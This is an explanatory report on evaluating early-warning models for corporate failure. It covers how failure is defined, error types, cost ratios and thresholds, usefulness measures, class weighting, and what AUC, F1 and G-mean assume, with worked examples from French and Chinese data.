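# How regulators should evaluate machine-learning early-warning models for corporate failure

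## What an early-warning model does and who relies on it

An early-warning model for corporate failure is a statistical rule that uses information about a company, mostly figures from its annual accounts, to produce a score for how likely the company is to fail within a set period. This period, called the horizon, is usually one to three years. The model's user sets a threshold and flags every firm that scores above it. Researchers have built such models since the 1960s. Many of the newer ones use machine learning, in which an algorithm searches thousands of past cases for patterns without needing a formula written in advance. Central banks, bank supervisors and ministries use both sorts of model, or check models that others have built. Both sorts make two kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. A *missed failure* is a firm that fails without being flagged, and a *false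 alarm* is a flagged firm that does not fail within the horizon.

### From a set of accounts to a decision

At the end of 2025, the French central bank rated 276,560 companies, according to the Banque de France's *Cotation Chiffres clés au 31 décembre 2025* (2026). A hypothetical joinery firm with sales of €2 million in 2024 would be above the sales threshold for a rating, which was €750,000 then and has been €1.25 million since January 2025. Under the procedure in the Banque de France's *ECAI Rating 2024 Performance Review* (2025), a model uses the firm's ratios and financial totals to estimate its probability of default. An analyst then weighs that probability together with qualitative information about the business and chooses one of 22 grades, which include 1+ for the strongest firms, 8 for extremely vulnerable ones and P for firms in bankruptcy proceedings.

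Suppose the joinery gets a 6, the grade for a company that "faces major uncertainties". A bank that uses these ratings to calculate its capital needs will count the joinery as a riskier borrower. The bank also cannot use its loan to the joinery as security when it borrows from the central bank, because in 2024 the limit for eligible loans was grade 4. This limit works as a threshold, so a grade worse than 4 is effectively a flag.

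The central bank's published default rates describe the final grades, which combine the model's output with an analyst's judgement. Anyone evaluating the model therefore can't tell from these rates alone whether the grades look good because the model is good or because analysts correct a mediocre one.

### What counts as failure

Before a model can learn to predict failure, someone has to decide which firms in the past data failed. The law offers no common definition of failure. Ghandour (2026) points out in *La défaillance économique* that the EU's insolvency regulations leave the definition of insolvency to each member state.

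The narrowest definition of failure in common use is a court filing. Gonzalez and Lê (2026), in *Défaillances d'entreprises*, the Banque de France's review of company failures, count a firm as failed when a court opens receivership or liquidation. This event is indisputable, but it comes late. The Banque de France therefore uses a wider category, default, for its rating statistics. Default also includes firms whose unpaid trade bills over six months exceed 10% of their purchases, once an analyst has confirmed the case. The bank reasons that a company in trouble often stops paying its suppliers' bills first, then its bank loans, then its bonds, and only then ends up in court.

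Ghandour's team, which interviewed 55 practitioners and surveyed about 650 more people, would date the start of failure even earlier. They describe economic failure as a gradual process that often begins years before a firm can no longer pay its debts. This description is probably right, but it is hard to turn into the yes-or-no outcome that a model needs.

Researchers also use other labels. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (Rech, Musa and colleagues, 2025) predicts which Chinese listed companies will receive "Special Treatment", a public distress label that the paper attributes to the country's securities regulator. About 80% of these labels follow two consecutive years of losses, so a company can receive one without missing a payment. *Learning probability of default and stress testing*, a European Central Bank working paper by Nocciola and Scaglioni, counts a default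 whenever a firm's cash and operating inflows in a quarter fall short of its financial expenses. A master's thesis by Clara Oberhößel counts only bankruptcies among listed US companies.

The choice moves the base rate, meaning the share of firms that fail within the horizon:

| What counts as failure | Firms | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy (Oberhößel) | US listed companies, 1998–2022 | 0.36% of firm-years |
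| Court proceedings or serious unpaid bills, one year (Banque de France) | French companies with a rating at the start of 2024 | 1.75% |
| The same, three years (Banque de France) | French companies with a rating at the start of 2022 | 3.68% |
| Special Treatment label (Rech and colleagues) | Chinese listed non-financial companies, 2007–2023 | 3.15% of firm-years |
| Cash below financial expenses (Nocciola and Scaglioni) | Sample of European non-financial companies | about 5% of quarterly observations |

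(Rech and colleagues report 3.05%, but their counts, 1,041 out of 33,097, give 3.15%.) The populations and definitions both differ, so the table cannot show how much of the spread comes from the definition alone. It does show that the claim "the model predicts failure" is incomplete without the definition of failure, the firms covered and the time horizon.

The base rate changes over time even when the definition of failure is fixed. Gonzalez and Lê count about 27,500 failures in France in 2021, when state aid during the pandemic kept weak companies from failing, and 68,602 in 2025. The yearly average for 2010–2019 was 59,342. The rebound also varied by firm size. By the end of 2025, failures of small and medium-sized firms were 68% above their 2010–2019 average, while failures of microenterprises were 12% above theirs.

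Trends in corporate failure can also differ depending on how failure is defined. Bednarek, Coulier and colleagues (2026), in *Rising bankruptcies, resilient loan books*, found that bankruptcies in the euro area had climbed past their pre-pandemic level while the share of bad loans in banks' corporate lending stayed broadly stable. They explain this partly by the size of the failing firms, which are mostly small; small and medium-sized firms account for only about 27% of corporate lending. Banks also work out or sell problem loans. Over those years, a model of bankruptcies would have had rather different outcomes to predict than a model of bad loans.

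### Who uses these models

Among public bodies, central banks use early-warning models the most, because they have to assess collateral. The Eurosystem, which consists of the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro area, may lend to commercial banks only against adequate collateral. A bank can pledge its loans to companies if those companies are creditworthy, so somebody has to judge whether they are. *Overview of central banks' in-house credit assessment systems in the euro area*, by Bingmer, Rossi and colleagues, explains that the central banks' own ratings let banks pledge loans that private lenders would normally refuse as collateral. Germany's Bundesbank combines statistical models with an analyst's assessment, much as France's central bank does.

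*Introducing statistical in-house credit assessment systems (S-ICASs) as an additional source* (Duarte, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer kind of system that rates small and medium-sized firms with little or no expert input. The central banks of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria were running such systems in 2025 under temporary rules, which the Eurosystem had used mainly to widen the pool of collateral during the pandemic. The Eurosystem decided to admit these systems to its permanent framework from 2026, with requirements for governance, monitoring and validation. Their scores come close to being the final decision, so a person is less likely to catch an error in the model.

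Bank supervisors more often review models built by others. Banks estimate each borrower's probability of default so that they can set aside money for expected losses, and supervisors have to judge whether those estimates are believable. They face the same question in stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. The European Central Bank uses its own set of models to check the projections that banks submit. According to Nocciola and Scaglioni, machine learning is largely absent from such toolkits. They propose a machine-learning model of company defaults to fill this gap, and link it to banks through each bank's loans.

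Ministries want to reach struggling companies while help can still make a difference, and France's Signaux Faibles programme scores firms for this purpose. Securities regulators want to know which listed companies investors should worry about. A forecast of the Chinese distress label would give a regulator a list of companies to examine before their second year of losses, although Rech and colleagues' model is an academic exercise.

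Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1023* (2019) obliges member states to give debtors access to "clear and transparent early warning tools", but does not oblige them to run predictive models. The tools must be able to detect circumstances that could lead to likely insolvency and signal to the debtor that it needs to act without delay. The article's examples are alerts when a debtor has missed certain payments, advisory services, and incentives for accountants or tax and social security authorities to tell a company about a bad development. All of these are optional, and none requires a predictive model. The duty is owed to debtors, so on the plain wording, a ministry that scored every company in the country but kept the list to itself would still have to give companies access to a warning tool.

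### Counting what the model gets right and wrong

Once the horizon has passed, every firm falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model flagged it and whether it failed. Suppose a model scores 1,000 firms, 20 of which fail within the year, and the threshold flags 100 of the 1,000.

| | Fails | Survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 14 | 86 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No flag | 6 (missed failures) | 894 | 900 |
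| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Recall* is the share of failing firms that the model flags, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of flagged firms that fail, here 14 out of 100, or 14%. Low precision is normal when failure is rare. There are 49 survivors for each failing firm, so even a small error rate among the survivors produces many false alarms.

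Accuracy, the share of all firms classified correctly, is close to useless here. The model classifies 908 firms correctly, or 90.8%, while a rule that never flags any firm gets 980 right. The same happens with real data. Rech and colleagues classified 3,884 companies for 2023, of which 51 were in distress. Their random forest (a method explained below), averaged over 14 training runs, caught about 38 of the 51 and raised about 553 false alarms. Its accuracy was 85%, but flagging no companies would have scored almost 99%.

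Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model. If only 10 of the 1,000 firms had failed, and the model had kept the same recall and the same error rate among survivors, it would have caught 7 firms and raised 87 false alarms. Its precision would have fallen from 14% to about 7%. A change this large in the base rate is realistic, since France had less than half its usual number of failures in 2021. A regulator who compares precision across years or countries without looking at the base rate will draw the wrong conclusion.

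Moving the threshold reduces either missed defaults or false alarms, but increases the other. Banque de France data illustrate this for the 339,191 companies that had a rating at the start of 2024, of which 5,932 defaulted within the year. Flagging every company graded 6+ or worse produces 29,255 flags, with a recall of 56% and a precision of 11%. Including the three grades just above (5+, 5 and 5-) raises recall to 78%, but roughly doubles the flags to 59,380 and lowers precision to 8%. The choice between such thresholds depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

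One popular measure, the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing firm has a higher score than a randomly chosen surviving one. The invented example contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.88 would mean that the failing firm scores higher in 17,248 of them. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some institutions instead report a Gini coefficient, which is roughly 2 × AUC − 1, so the Banque de France's one-year Gini of 73% for 2024 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.87. The AUC is useful for comparing rankings, but it does not show how many false alarms a user would face at the threshold in use.

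Statisticians call the two errors Type I and Type II, but papers in this field disagree about which is which. *Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015), which predicts banking crises in whole countries, defines Type I errors as missed crises and Type II errors as false alarms. Rech and colleagues use Type I for false alarms and Type II for missed failures, but they mix up the two in their results table, where the rows on Type II errors carry the comment "AI reduces Type I". For the 1,000 invented firms, the "Type I error rate" would be 30% under the first definition (6 missed failures out of 20) and about 9% under the second (86 false alarms out of 980 survivors). Both usages are valid, since the labels depend on whether the starting hypothesis is that a firm is sound or that it will fail. The rest of this report uses only the plain names, missed failure and false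 alarm.

### The main families of models

The oldest model still in wide use is the Z-score of Edward Altman, a finance scholar in New York, from *Financial Ratios, Discriminant Analysis and the Prediction of Corporate Bankruptcy* (1968). It is a weighted sum of five ratios:

Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

X₁, X₂ and X₃ are working capital, retained earnings and operating profit, each divided by total assets. X₄ is the market value of the company's shares divided by its liabilities, and X₅ is sales divided by total assets. A higher Z indicates a healthier firm, the opposite of most scores. A manufacturer with values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 and 1.10 gets a Z of about 2.1. Altman's scheme classes firms below 1.81 as distressed and firms above 2.99 as safe, so this one falls in the grey zone between them. Altman derived the weights from 66 manufacturers, half of them bankrupt.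 Because failure was so common in that sample, the cut-offs can't be read as probabilities for an ordinary population of firms. Bednarek and colleagues still track the measure for the euro area in 2026.

Logistic regression, which James Ohlson applied to bankruptcy in 1980, also starts from a weighted sum but converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

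Its weakness is that each ratio's weight stays fixed whatever the other ratios are, unless the analyst adds an interaction term by hand. This matters because heavy debt that is harmless for a company with plenty of cash may cause a company with little cash to fail.

Decision trees handle such combinations by applying a series of tests, such as whether debt is above a certain level and, if so, whether cash is below another. A single tree is unreliable, so a *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees, each built on a different sample of the data with a random selection of ratios available at each split. *Boosted trees* are built one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Neither method produces a formula that people can read to follow its reasoning, so users turn to explanation tools such as SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the model's inputs.

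All of these except a ready-made formula like the Z-score need a *training window*, the span of past years from which the model learns. A fair test, called an *out-of-time test*, uses later years than any used to build the model. Rech and colleagues, for instance, trained on data up to 2022 and tested on 2023. Besides the ranking, a test can check *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed failure rates. Among firms with a predicted risk of 5%, about 5 in 100 should fail. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. For example, tripling every probability, from 1% to 3% and from 4% to 12%, doesn't change the AUC because the ranking stays the same.

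Out-of-time tests matter because of *concept drift*, a change over time in how firms' characteristics relate to failure. This differs from a moving base rate, and the pandemic years brought both. Bednarek and colleagues found that weaker output, employment and profits in a country went together with a rising share of bad loans between 2015 and 2024, except in 2020 and 2021, when public support broke the link. Gonzalez and Lê found a slower shift in France. The median failing firm had debts worth 25% of its balance sheet in 2019 and 31% in 2025, while the figure for surviving firms stayed at around 17%. Failing firms in 2025 also had more cash and better margins than those that failed in 2019, so a model with a cash threshold set on 2019 data could have missed some of the 2025 failures.

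## How error costs determine the threshold

The longer of the two Banque de France lists compared above has about 30,000 more companies and includes about 1,300 more of the firms that defaulted in 2024. Whether identifying those extra failures justifies the extra alarms depends on the *cost ratio*, k, the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one missed failure. Somebody has to choose k, and the choice is partly political. The threshold then follows from k by simple arithmetic, provided the model's probabilities are accurate.

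### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Take one firm that has a probability p of failing within the horizon. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed failure k units, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If a supervisor flags the firm, the decision turns out wrong only if the firm survives, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If the supervisor leaves the firm alone, the decision turns out wrong only if the firm fails, so the expected cost is kp. Flagging is cheaper when

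1 − p < kp, which rearranges to p > 1 / (1 + k)

If missing a failure is 10 times as bad as a false alarm (k = 10), the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. At k = 35 it is 1/36, or 2.8%, so the supervisor should flag a firm that has a 97% chance of surviving. The threshold is 50% only when the two errors are equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning algorithms implicitly use this 50% threshold.

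Some papers invert the formula. Equation 17 of *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) puts the cost of a missed failure in the numerator, which makes the threshold k / (1 + k). At k = 10, a supervisor who followed it would flag only firms with a failure probability above 91%, and would flag even fewer as missed failures became more costly. The formula would be correct if the model estimated the probability of survival and the supervisor flagged firms below the threshold, but the paper's loss calculations use the probability of default. The error probably didn't affect the paper's results, because its software tries many thresholds and picks the one with the lowest cost. *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2021) gives the correct formula but swaps the two costs in one sentence of the text. Readers can catch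 both errors by checking that the threshold falls as missed failures become more costly.

Correct decisions are rarely free, however. A visit to a company costs the same whether or not the company was about to fail, and help doesn't always work. Elkan's general version of the rule allows for this by defining k as the extra cost of missing a failing firm rather than flagging it, divided by the extra cost of flagging a sound firm rather than leaving it alone. Suppose a visit costs €2,000, a failure costs €100,000, and a visit prevents one failure in five. A visit to a failing firm then saves €20,000 on average, or €18,000 after subtracting the cost of the visit, so k is 18,000 / 2,000 = 9 and the threshold is 10%. Simply dividing the cost of a failure by the cost of a visit would give k = 50 and a threshold of 2%. A ministry that used the 2% threshold would send staff to many firms where the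 visit costs more than it saves.

The same reasoning applies to groups of firms. Of the roughly 30,000 companies that appear only on the longer Banque de France list, about 4.3% defaulted, or one for every 22 false alarms. Adding them is worthwhile only if k is above about 22. The longer list as a whole has 12 false alarms per default caught, so judging the extension by that figure would make it seem worthwhile even if k were only slightly above 12.

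Because the rule compares p with a fixed threshold, the probabilities have to be right near that threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about medical predictions. A badly calibrated model can still support the best decisions if the cases it scores above the threshold have a true risk above it and the cases it scores below have a lower one. A regulator with k = 10 should therefore check whether about 9 in 100 firms with scores near 9% failed, and can worry much less about whether a score of 60% should have been 40%. Good calibration alone isn't sufficient, because a model that gave every firm the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but no help in telling firms apart.

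### Comparing a model with having no model

A supervisor without a model can still flag nobody or flag everybody. Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, a European Central Bank working paper on financial crises, introduced a measure called *usefulness* that compares a model with the better of these two rules. Holopainen and Sarlin use it too. In terms of k, the calculation goes like this:

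- cost with the model = k × missed failures + false alarms
- cost without it = k × failing firms, or the number of surviving firms, whichever is smaller
- absolute usefulness = cost without the model − cost with it
- relative usefulness = absolute usefulness / cost without the model

A perfect model has a relative usefulness of 100%. A negative figure means that the supervisor would do better to ignore the model. (Sarlin gives missed crises a weight μ and false alarms a weight 1 − μ, so k = μ / (1 − μ). The relative figure is the same either way.)

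For the invented model in the previous section, with its 14 catches, 6 missed failures and 86 false alarms, usefulness depends heavily on k:

| k | Cost of flagging nobody | Cost of flagging everybody | Cost with the model | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 980 | 116 | −16% |
| 10 | 200 | 980 | 146 | 27% |
| 49 | 980 | 980 | 380 | 61% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 980 | 686 | 30% |

Relative usefulness is highest when k equals the number of surviving firms per failing firm, here 49, because the two rules that use no model (flagging every firm and flagging none) then produce the same loss. A developer who is free to choose k can pick a value that makes the model look better, so regulators should ask for the relative usefulness at their own k.

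The *break-even ratio* is the cost ratio k below which using the model is worse than flagging no firms. It equals the number of false alarms per failure caught, here 86 / 14, or about 6.1. It can also be calculated from precision alone, as 1 / precision − 1. Precision falls as failures become rarer, so the break-even ratio rises. Halving the base rate takes it from about 6 to about 12. Above k = 149, flagging every firm would cost less than using this model.

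A model that seems excellent can still have a high break-even ratio. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent and 99% of legitimate transactions. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the detector's alarms are false, or about ten false alarms per fraud caught. The detector as it stands is therefore not worth using for anyone whose k is below 10.

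Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, object that Sarlin's measure is not robust to small changes in the preference parameter. It is indeed sensitive, since moving μ from 0.98 to 0.99 raises k from 49 to 99 and halves the threshold from 2% to 1%. Stating preferences as k makes the size of this seemingly small change obvious.

Alessi and Detken prefer a simpler measure that weights the two error *rates*, meaning the share of crises missed and the share of quiet periods with a false alarm. Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that the two measures are equivalent if the weights match, but that the matching weights depend on the base rate. Giving the two error rates equal weight amounts to k = 49 when 2% of firms fail and k = 99 when 1% do. A regulator using equal weights would therefore need a reason to give each missed failure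 about twice as much weight, relative to a false alarm, when half as many firms fail.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz also tested the common practice of choosing the threshold with the highest usefulness in past data. They re-estimated a model of financial crises in 28 countries each quarter from 2005 to 2009. At k = 4 the rule gives a constant threshold of 20%, while the best threshold in past data varied between about 13% and 28%. The varying thresholds led to 60 missed pre-crisis observations and 132 false alarms, for a total error cost of 60 × 4 + 132 = 372. The fixed threshold led to 47 and 146, for a cost of 334. Signalling a crisis in every country every quarter would have cost only 187, because the test period included the run-up to the global financial crisis and pre-crisis quarters were much more common than before.

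The tuned threshold did better at two of the four cost ratios in that test, although the fixed one did better in most resamples at three of them. The stronger argument for a fixed threshold is stability, since a firm whose risk hasn't changed shouldn't receive a warning just because the threshold moved. But a fixed threshold relies on calibrated probabilities. Elkan notes that some simple models rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, and recommends finding the threshold from data for these models. The alternative is to recalibrate the probabilities and then apply the rule.

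### A worked example with Chinese companies

Rech and colleagues' results for 2023, which cover 51 distressed and 3,833 healthy companies, show how the choice of model depends on k. Three of their six models are relevant here, in the versions that use indicators of AI adoption alongside financial ratios. Logistic regression caught 36.00 distressed companies and raised 492.79 false alarms. A support vector machine, which separates the two groups with the widest possible margin, caught 38.64 and raised 569.79. A neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, caught 39.36 and raised 628.14. The counts are fractional because they are averages over 14 training windows.

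The table gives the total cost of each option, in units of one false alarm, with the lowest in bold:

| k | Flag nobody | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Neural network | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **510** | 643 | 693 | 745 | 3,833 |
| 20 | 1,020 | **793** | 817 | 861 | 3,833 |
| 50 | 2,550 | 1,243 | **1,188** | 1,210 | 3,833 |
| 100 | 5,100 | 1,993 | 1,806 | **1,792** | 3,833 |
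| 300 | 15,300 | 4,993 | 4,278 | 4,120 | **3,833** |

Logistic regression has the lowest break-even ratio of the six models, 492.79 / 36.00, or about 13.7. When k is below that, none of the models beats flagging nobody. The support vector machine catches 2.64 more distressed firms than logistic regression but raises 77 more false alarms, or about 29 per extra catch, so it becomes the better choice once k passes 29. The neural network catches 0.72 more than the support vector machine, with 58.35 more false alarms, and becomes the better choice when k is above about 81. Above about 275, flagging every company is the best option. The other three models are not the best option at any k.

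The switch at 81 depends on an average difference of less than one company out of 51, and another test year could easily move or remove it. The break-even ratio of 13.7 is more stable. With the same number of false alarms, it would have been 14.9 if logistic regression had caught three fewer companies and 12.6 if it had caught three more.

All these figures use one threshold per model. With a higher threshold, logistic regression would flag fewer firms, probably with better precision, and might well have positive usefulness at k = 10. A model with accurate probabilities and a threshold of 1 / (1 + k) can't do worse than flagging nobody, except by bad luck, because it flags a firm only when the expected cost of missing a failure exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. When a model has negative usefulness, the evaluator should therefore check its threshold and calibration before rejecting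 it.

### Cost ratios hidden in class weights

Developers often change the threshold without meaning to. When failures are rare, an algorithm can do well in training even if it predicts them poorly, so a common remedy is to give each failing firm more weight. Rech and colleagues used *inverse-frequency weights*. If n₁ of the n training observations are distressed and n₀ are healthy, each distressed one gets a weight of n / (2n₁) and each healthy one n / (2n₀), so a distressed observation counts n₀ / n₁ times as much as a healthy one.

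The weights inflate the model's scores. If p is a firm's true probability of distress and q is the score that a weighted model gives it, then in theory

q / (1 − q) = (n₀ / n₁) × p / (1 − p)

The usual cut-off, q > 0.5, flags a firm when the right-hand side exceeds 1, which is the same as p / (1 − p) > n₁ / n₀. Under the threshold rule, a supervisor should flag a firm when p / (1 − p) > 1 / k. These conditions match when k = n₀ / n₁, so using the weights with a 0.5 cut-off amounts to setting the cost ratio equal to the number of healthy firms per distressed firm in the training data. Rech and colleagues' full panel had 32,056 healthy and 1,041 distressed observations, which gives a cost ratio of about 31 and an actual threshold for p of about 3.1%. Each shorter training window has its own ratio.

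A ratio of 31 may be reasonable, but it comes from a count of firms, not a judgement about harm. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, criticises setting costs in inverse proportion to class size, because people do it for convenience without considering how serious each error is.

Officials could also easily mistake the scores for probabilities of failure. With these weights, a score of 50% corresponds to a risk of about 3%, and a score of 80% to a risk of about 11%.

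Weights do no harm if the developer derives them from k. Sarlin and von Schweinitz give each crisis observation a weight of μ and each quiet one a weight of 1 − μ, then use a cut-off of 0.5. This works about as well as a fixed threshold on ordinary probabilities. Elkan proves the corresponding rule for rebalancing a data set. To make a cut-off of 0.5 suit a cost ratio of 10, the developer should give each surviving firm a tenth of its normal weight.

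Elkan nevertheless advises against relying on rebalancing the training data, and argues that it has little effect on standard decision trees. However, *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* cites experiments by Maloof (2003) in which rebalancing gave virtually the same results as moving the threshold. Elkan's recommendation, to train on the data as they are and put the costs into the threshold, avoids this dispute. It also keeps k visible, so a regulator can change it without retraining the model.

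### When the base rate changes

A model learns the base rate of its training years along with everything else. Elkan gives a formula for correcting its probabilities when the base rate moves from b to b′. It is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose the base rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, roughly in line with the rise in the number of French failures between 2021 and 2025. A firm that the old model scores at 4% now has a risk of about 9.6%. At k = 10 the supervisor should flag the firm, but will not do so if they use the uncorrected score.

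With inverse-frequency weights and a cut-off of 0.5, the assumed cost ratio changes with the base rate. Rech and colleagues' test year had about 75 healthy companies for each distressed one, compared with 31 in the whole panel. If only the base rate had changed, a firm at the cut-off would have had a 1.3% risk of failure instead of 3.1%. Flagging that firm makes sense only if a missed failure is at least as bad as 75 false alarms. The same settings would therefore have implied more than twice the original cost ratio, even though nobody had decided that failures had become more harmful.

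Elkan's correction assumes that the proportion of failing firms has changed, but that failing and surviving firms each look the way they used to. Flores and colleagues contrast this with the case where the mix of cases changes but a given set of characteristics still carries the same risk. If failures rise because more companies have weak accounts, and weak accounts are as risky as before, the model's scores already reflect the rise, so correcting them would count it twice.

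Corporate failure probably involves some of each, along with concept drift that fits neither description, such as the rising indebtedness of failing French firms. The safest course is to check calibration near the threshold every year, using the latest year with known outcomes. Because the models predict failure one to three years ahead, even this check will detect changes late.

### When staff can visit only a fixed number of firms

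The threshold rule assumes that someone can follow up every flag. If an office can make only 100 visits a year, it should rank the firms by score and visit the top 100, which makes the hundredth firm's score the threshold. Elkan's correction for a new base rate doesn't change this list, because it keeps the firms in the same order.

The cost ratio still has two uses. The office can use it to decide when to stop early, because visiting a firm with a risk below 1 / (1 + k) isn't worthwhile even if staff have time. The office can also use it to identify a staff shortage. Suppose the ministry believes that k is 35, which implies a threshold of 2.8%, but the hundredth firm on the list has a risk of 6%. The office is then behaving as if k were about 16, and each extra visit would go to a firm well above the ministry's threshold. This is an argument for more inspectors, and it relies on calibrated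 probabilities, even though ranking the firms doesn't.

Ranking firms by probability alone is right only if all failures do similar harm and all visits take similar effort. The expected job loss is 20 at a firm with 500 employees and a 4% risk of failure, but one at a firm with 10 employees and a 10% risk. An office that aims to protect jobs should visit the larger firm first. Sarlin's usefulness measure lets the user account for such differences by weighting each observation by its importance.

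A capacity limit also changes how to compare models. In the example above, logistic regression flagged about 529 Chinese companies and the neural network about 668, so a regulator with time for 529 reviews learns little from their totals. A fair comparison counts the distressed firms among each model's top 529. Because the regulator can no longer flag every firm, the natural alternative to the model is to choose firms at random. In the invented example, 100 random visits would find 2 failing firms on average, while the model's list contains 14.

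The AUC is a poor substitute for such a count. Hand shows that it is closely related to recall averaged equally over every capacity, from visiting no firms to visiting all of them. Nine-tenths of that range is irrelevant to an office that can visit at most a tenth of firms.

### What AUC, F1 and G-mean assume about costs

Many studies report none of these costs and instead rank models by a single summary measure. Hand and colleagues applied ten such measures to four types of model on two data sets, and found that the ranking could change radically depending on the measure. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) explain that this happens because each measure implicitly sets the costs of the two errors in a way the user doesn't control.

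For some measures the implied cost ratio is easy to calculate. It is the number of extra false alarms that exactly cancels the benefit of one extra catch. For accuracy it is 1, since every error counts the same. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × failures caught / (2 × failures caught + false alarms + missed failures)

F1 stays the same if each additional failure caught brings 2 / F1 − 1 additional false alarms. In Rech and colleagues' 2023 test, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.126, which implies about 15 false alarms per additional failure caught. In their 2021 test, its F1 was 0.300, which implies about 6. F1 therefore gives missed failures less weight relative to false alarms when the model does well or failures are more common, which is hard to justify.

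The *G-mean* is the square root of the product of recall and the share of healthy firms the model leaves unflagged. Its implied ratio is the number of healthy firms left unflagged divided by the number of failures caught. For logistic regression, that is 3,340 / 36, or about 93.

These differences are large enough to change which model wins:

| Measure | Implied cost ratio, 2023 test | Highest-scoring model |
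|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | Logistic regression (flagging nobody would score higher) |
| F1 | 15–16 | Logistic regression |
| AUC | A mixture that differs between models | Support vector machine |
| G-mean | 81–93 | Support vector machine and neural network, tied |

The results agree with the cost calculation. Logistic regression had the lowest error cost at k = 15, and the support vector machine and the neural network had almost the same error cost at ratios just above 81. A researcher who chooses one of these measures because it is customary also implicitly chooses a cost ratio, which determines which model ranks first.

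The AUC is a more complicated case because it doesn't use a threshold. An evaluator who doesn't know k can calculate the model's cost at every possible k, using the best threshold for each, and then average the results with more weight on the likelier values. Hand proved that the AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but with weights that come from the model's own scores. If a calibrated model gives most firms a score between 1% and 2%, its AUC mainly reflects how it performs at values of k between about 50 and 100. If its scores were more spread out, its AUC would reflect other values. Hand calls this incoherent because the relative harm of the two errors depends on the problem, not on the model being tested.

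Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They assumed instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, and that every division of the total cost between the two errors is equally likely. Under these assumptions, which are the same for every model, the expected loss falls linearly as the AUC rises. They also pointed out that nobody disputes the AUC as a measure of ranking.

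The reply shows that the AUC can be coherent, but not that it suits a supervisor. Flach and colleagues' assumptions put half of the weight on cases where a false alarm is worse than a missed failure, and only an eleventh on cases where a missed failure is more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. They also assume that the threshold is set at the score of a randomly drawn firm, which nobody does in practice. With a base rate of 2%, their formula implies that raising the AUC from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce the expected loss by less than 1%.

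Hand's proposed replacement, the *H-measure*, averages over cost ratios with the same weights for every model. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) defend it as a way to take the application into account without fixing an exact cost ratio. Its original default weights are poorly suited to corporate failure because they centre on equal costs and place only about 2% of the weight on ratios above 10. Hand says researchers who have views about the costs should supply their own weights, and this is the only sensible way to use the measure for early-warning models.

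A rough range for k is often enough to choose between models. Drummond and Holte's *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an earlier warning that an average over all cost ratios is worthless if the true ratio is known to lie on one side of the point where the ranking of two models reverses. A supervisor who is sure that k is between 15 and 25 can choose logistic regression in the Chinese example, despite the support vector machine's higher AUC.

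Lombardo and colleagues propose *weighted accuracy*, which builds k into ordinary accuracy and ranks models in the same order as their total cost. It works well for choosing between models but poorly for deciding whether to use one at all. In their own example, k is 9 and 20 of 100 cases are positive. A model that catches 15 of them with 30 false alarms has a weighted accuracy of 71%, compared with about 30% for flagging nobody. They leave out the comparison with flagging everybody, which would score 69%, so the model's relative usefulness is only 6%.

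## What missed failures and false alarms cost

The most quoted cost ratio in bankruptcy prediction is 35, which comes from American bank loans of the early 1970s. Edward Altman, who devised the Z-score, calculated it with Robert Haldeman and P. Narayanan for *ZETA Analysis* (1977), which introduced a successor to that model. Later authors have tended to borrow the figure or assume their own. But it is a lender's ratio, and a lender can avoid the whole loss by refusing the loan, which a ministry can't do.

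### How bank loans gave a ratio of 35

Altman, Haldeman and Narayanan had in mind a bank officer who must grant or refuse a loan. A missed failure is then a loan that the bank grants and the borrower fails to repay. A false alarm is a refused loan that the borrower would have repaid. They expressed both costs as shares of the loan:

- cost of a missed failure = 1 − (loan losses recovered / gross loan losses)
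- cost of a false alarm = r − i

Here r is the interest rate on the refused loan and i is what the bank earns by using the money elsewhere.

The data on the cost of a missed failure covered 1971 to 1975 and came from the annual reports of 26 of the largest US banks and a questionnaire answered by 33 smaller banks in the Southeast. Comparing recoveries with the same year's write-offs gave a loss of 77–83% of the amount written off, while comparing them with the previous year's write-offs gave 69–72%. The estimate chosen was 70%, because the exceptionally bad year 1975 was thought to have distorted the higher figures.

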